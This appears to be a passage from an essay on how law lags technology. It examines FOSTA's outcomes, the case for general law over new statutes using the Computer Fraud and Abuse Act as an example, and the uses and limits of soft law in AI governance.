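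Twelve months is fast for Congress, but the problem was already known in 2010, when state attorneys general asked Backpage, the best-known of these websites, to close its adult section. A response can be both late and hasty, because years of inaction build pressure to pass whatever bill is available.

A GAO audit in June 2021 found that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal provision once in three years, and that nobody had won damages under its provision for victims. Prosecutors told the GAO that the law was new and that they had succeeded with older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering. Federal agents had seized Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA. The online commercial sex market then split among many sites, some of them abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence.

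Other websites reacted to the law without waiting for a prosecution. Craigslist closed its personal ads section two days after the Senate's vote. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their allies, 72% of the 98 people who worked online said their income had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used websites to screen clients or to avoid working on the street.

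The survey was small and not random, and the group opposes FOSTA. It also can't separate FOSTA's effects from those of Backpage's closure, which happened in the same week under other laws. But FOSTA's benefits are at least as poorly documented as its harms. The effects of Australia's even faster law on violent videos are also poorly documented.

Reviewers tend to find only what legislators ask them to look for. FOSTA included a review clause of a kind, which required the GAO's audit. The clause covered damages and restitution but not the effects on sex workers, and later bills to study those effects did not pass.

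### The case for general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) proposes solving the problem by passing fewer new laws. Courts can apply old principles such as negligence to new facts after both sides have presented evidence about a real injury. But legislators, Dickinson argues, have to guess how a technology will develop, often with advice from the companies they mean to regulate. Dickinson therefore favors letting innovation proceed by default and providing remedies after harm occurs.

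New rules can favour large companies. Dickinson mentions a Mississippi law that requires social networks to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state in 2025, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

Dickinson's main example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Employers then used it against staff who had broken office computer policies. The Supreme Court did not settle the dispute over its scope until 2021, when it ruled that people don't violate the act merely by misusing information they are allowed to access.

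This example partly undermines the argument. The trouble came from broad wording, which Dickinson generally recommends, and the courts took 25 years after the amendment to narrow it. The Act also had an early success in 1988, when prosecutors could use the two-year-old law to charge a student who had released a program that spread to 5–10% of the computers on the internet.

A law can use rules, which state exactly what people may do, or standards, such as "reasonable care", which leave the details to a court. Standards adapt better, but people have to guess what they mean. Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a "reasonable" speed standard in 1995 and returned to a numerical limit after the state's highest court found the standard too vague.

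The platform cases give Dickinson some support. The 1968 Fair Housing Act covered Facebook's algorithm without amendment. But Section 230 prevented American courts from applying ordinary negligence law to most harmful posts. Remedies after the event also can't address a harm that is irreversible, or one so small and widespread that no victim sues.

### Soft law

Soft law can be introduced quickly, without legislation. It includes principles, codes of conduct, private standards and other commitments that governments can't directly enforce. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant found 634 such programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the public sector created 36% of them, and only about 30% of all the programmes publicly mentioned any way to enforce or implement them.

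Most soft law programmes were undemanding. *Soft law 2.0*, by Gutierrez and Marchant, counts 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, but only 16 certification or voluntary programmes and 12 voluntary moratoriums or bans.

Marchant still defends soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), because the alternative is often no rule at all. When he wrote it, the United States had no law specific to nanotechnology, 15 years after he had heard people insist that only legislation could govern it. Soft law can also have force if somebody controls something that companies or researchers want. Leading journals, for example, won't publish stem cell research that doesn't follow agreed standards. Insurers could similarly refuse cover to those who ignore standards.

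Marchant concedes that AI is a harder case, since companies would have to give up profits to follow some guidelines, such as not manipulating their users. Voluntary schemes can also prolong the lag, as they may have done with online tracking. That is less likely if a scheme has a deadline for showing results and a regulator can step in if the scheme misses it.
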